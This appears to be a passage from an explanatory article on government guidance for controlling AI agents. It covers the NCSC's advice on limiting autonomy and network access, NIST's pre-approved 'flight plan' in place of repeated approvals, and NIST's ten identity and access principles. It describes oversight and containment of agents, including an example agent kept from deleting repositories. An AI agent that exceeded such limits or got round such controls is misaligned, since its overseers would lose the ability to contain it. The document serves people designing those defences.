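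Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) puts more weight on narrow access. In its interim advice of August 2026, it tells organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs. For riskier uses, it recommends blocking network connections by default where possible and allowing only necessary ones (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, 2026). It also warns against relying only on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework. In its May guidance, the NCSC also recommends limiting when agents may act, and says an agent is not ready for use if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*).

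It would be impractical for a person to approve every outbound network connection from an agent that opens thousands a day. An organisation can instead use an allow-list to permit connections to known destinations, so that a person reviews only the unusual ones.

NIST is more sceptical of frequent approvals. In an August post, it compared approval fatigue to the way people accept repeated login prompts by reflex. As an alternative, it described a "flight plan", approved in advance, that limits what the agent may do, according to @IT's Japanese article *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. For the tidying agent, the plan could allow it to list all forty repositories and archive up to five, but not delete any. The manager would approve the plan once, and the system would block anything outside it.

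NIST followed this in October with ten principles for managing agents' identities and access. Under these principles, agents should have minimal, temporary and revocable access, and people should be brought in as the stakes rise, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. It has also proposed more detailed sets of controls for single agents and for groups of agents, so companies may later get more specific advice on how to apply the principles.
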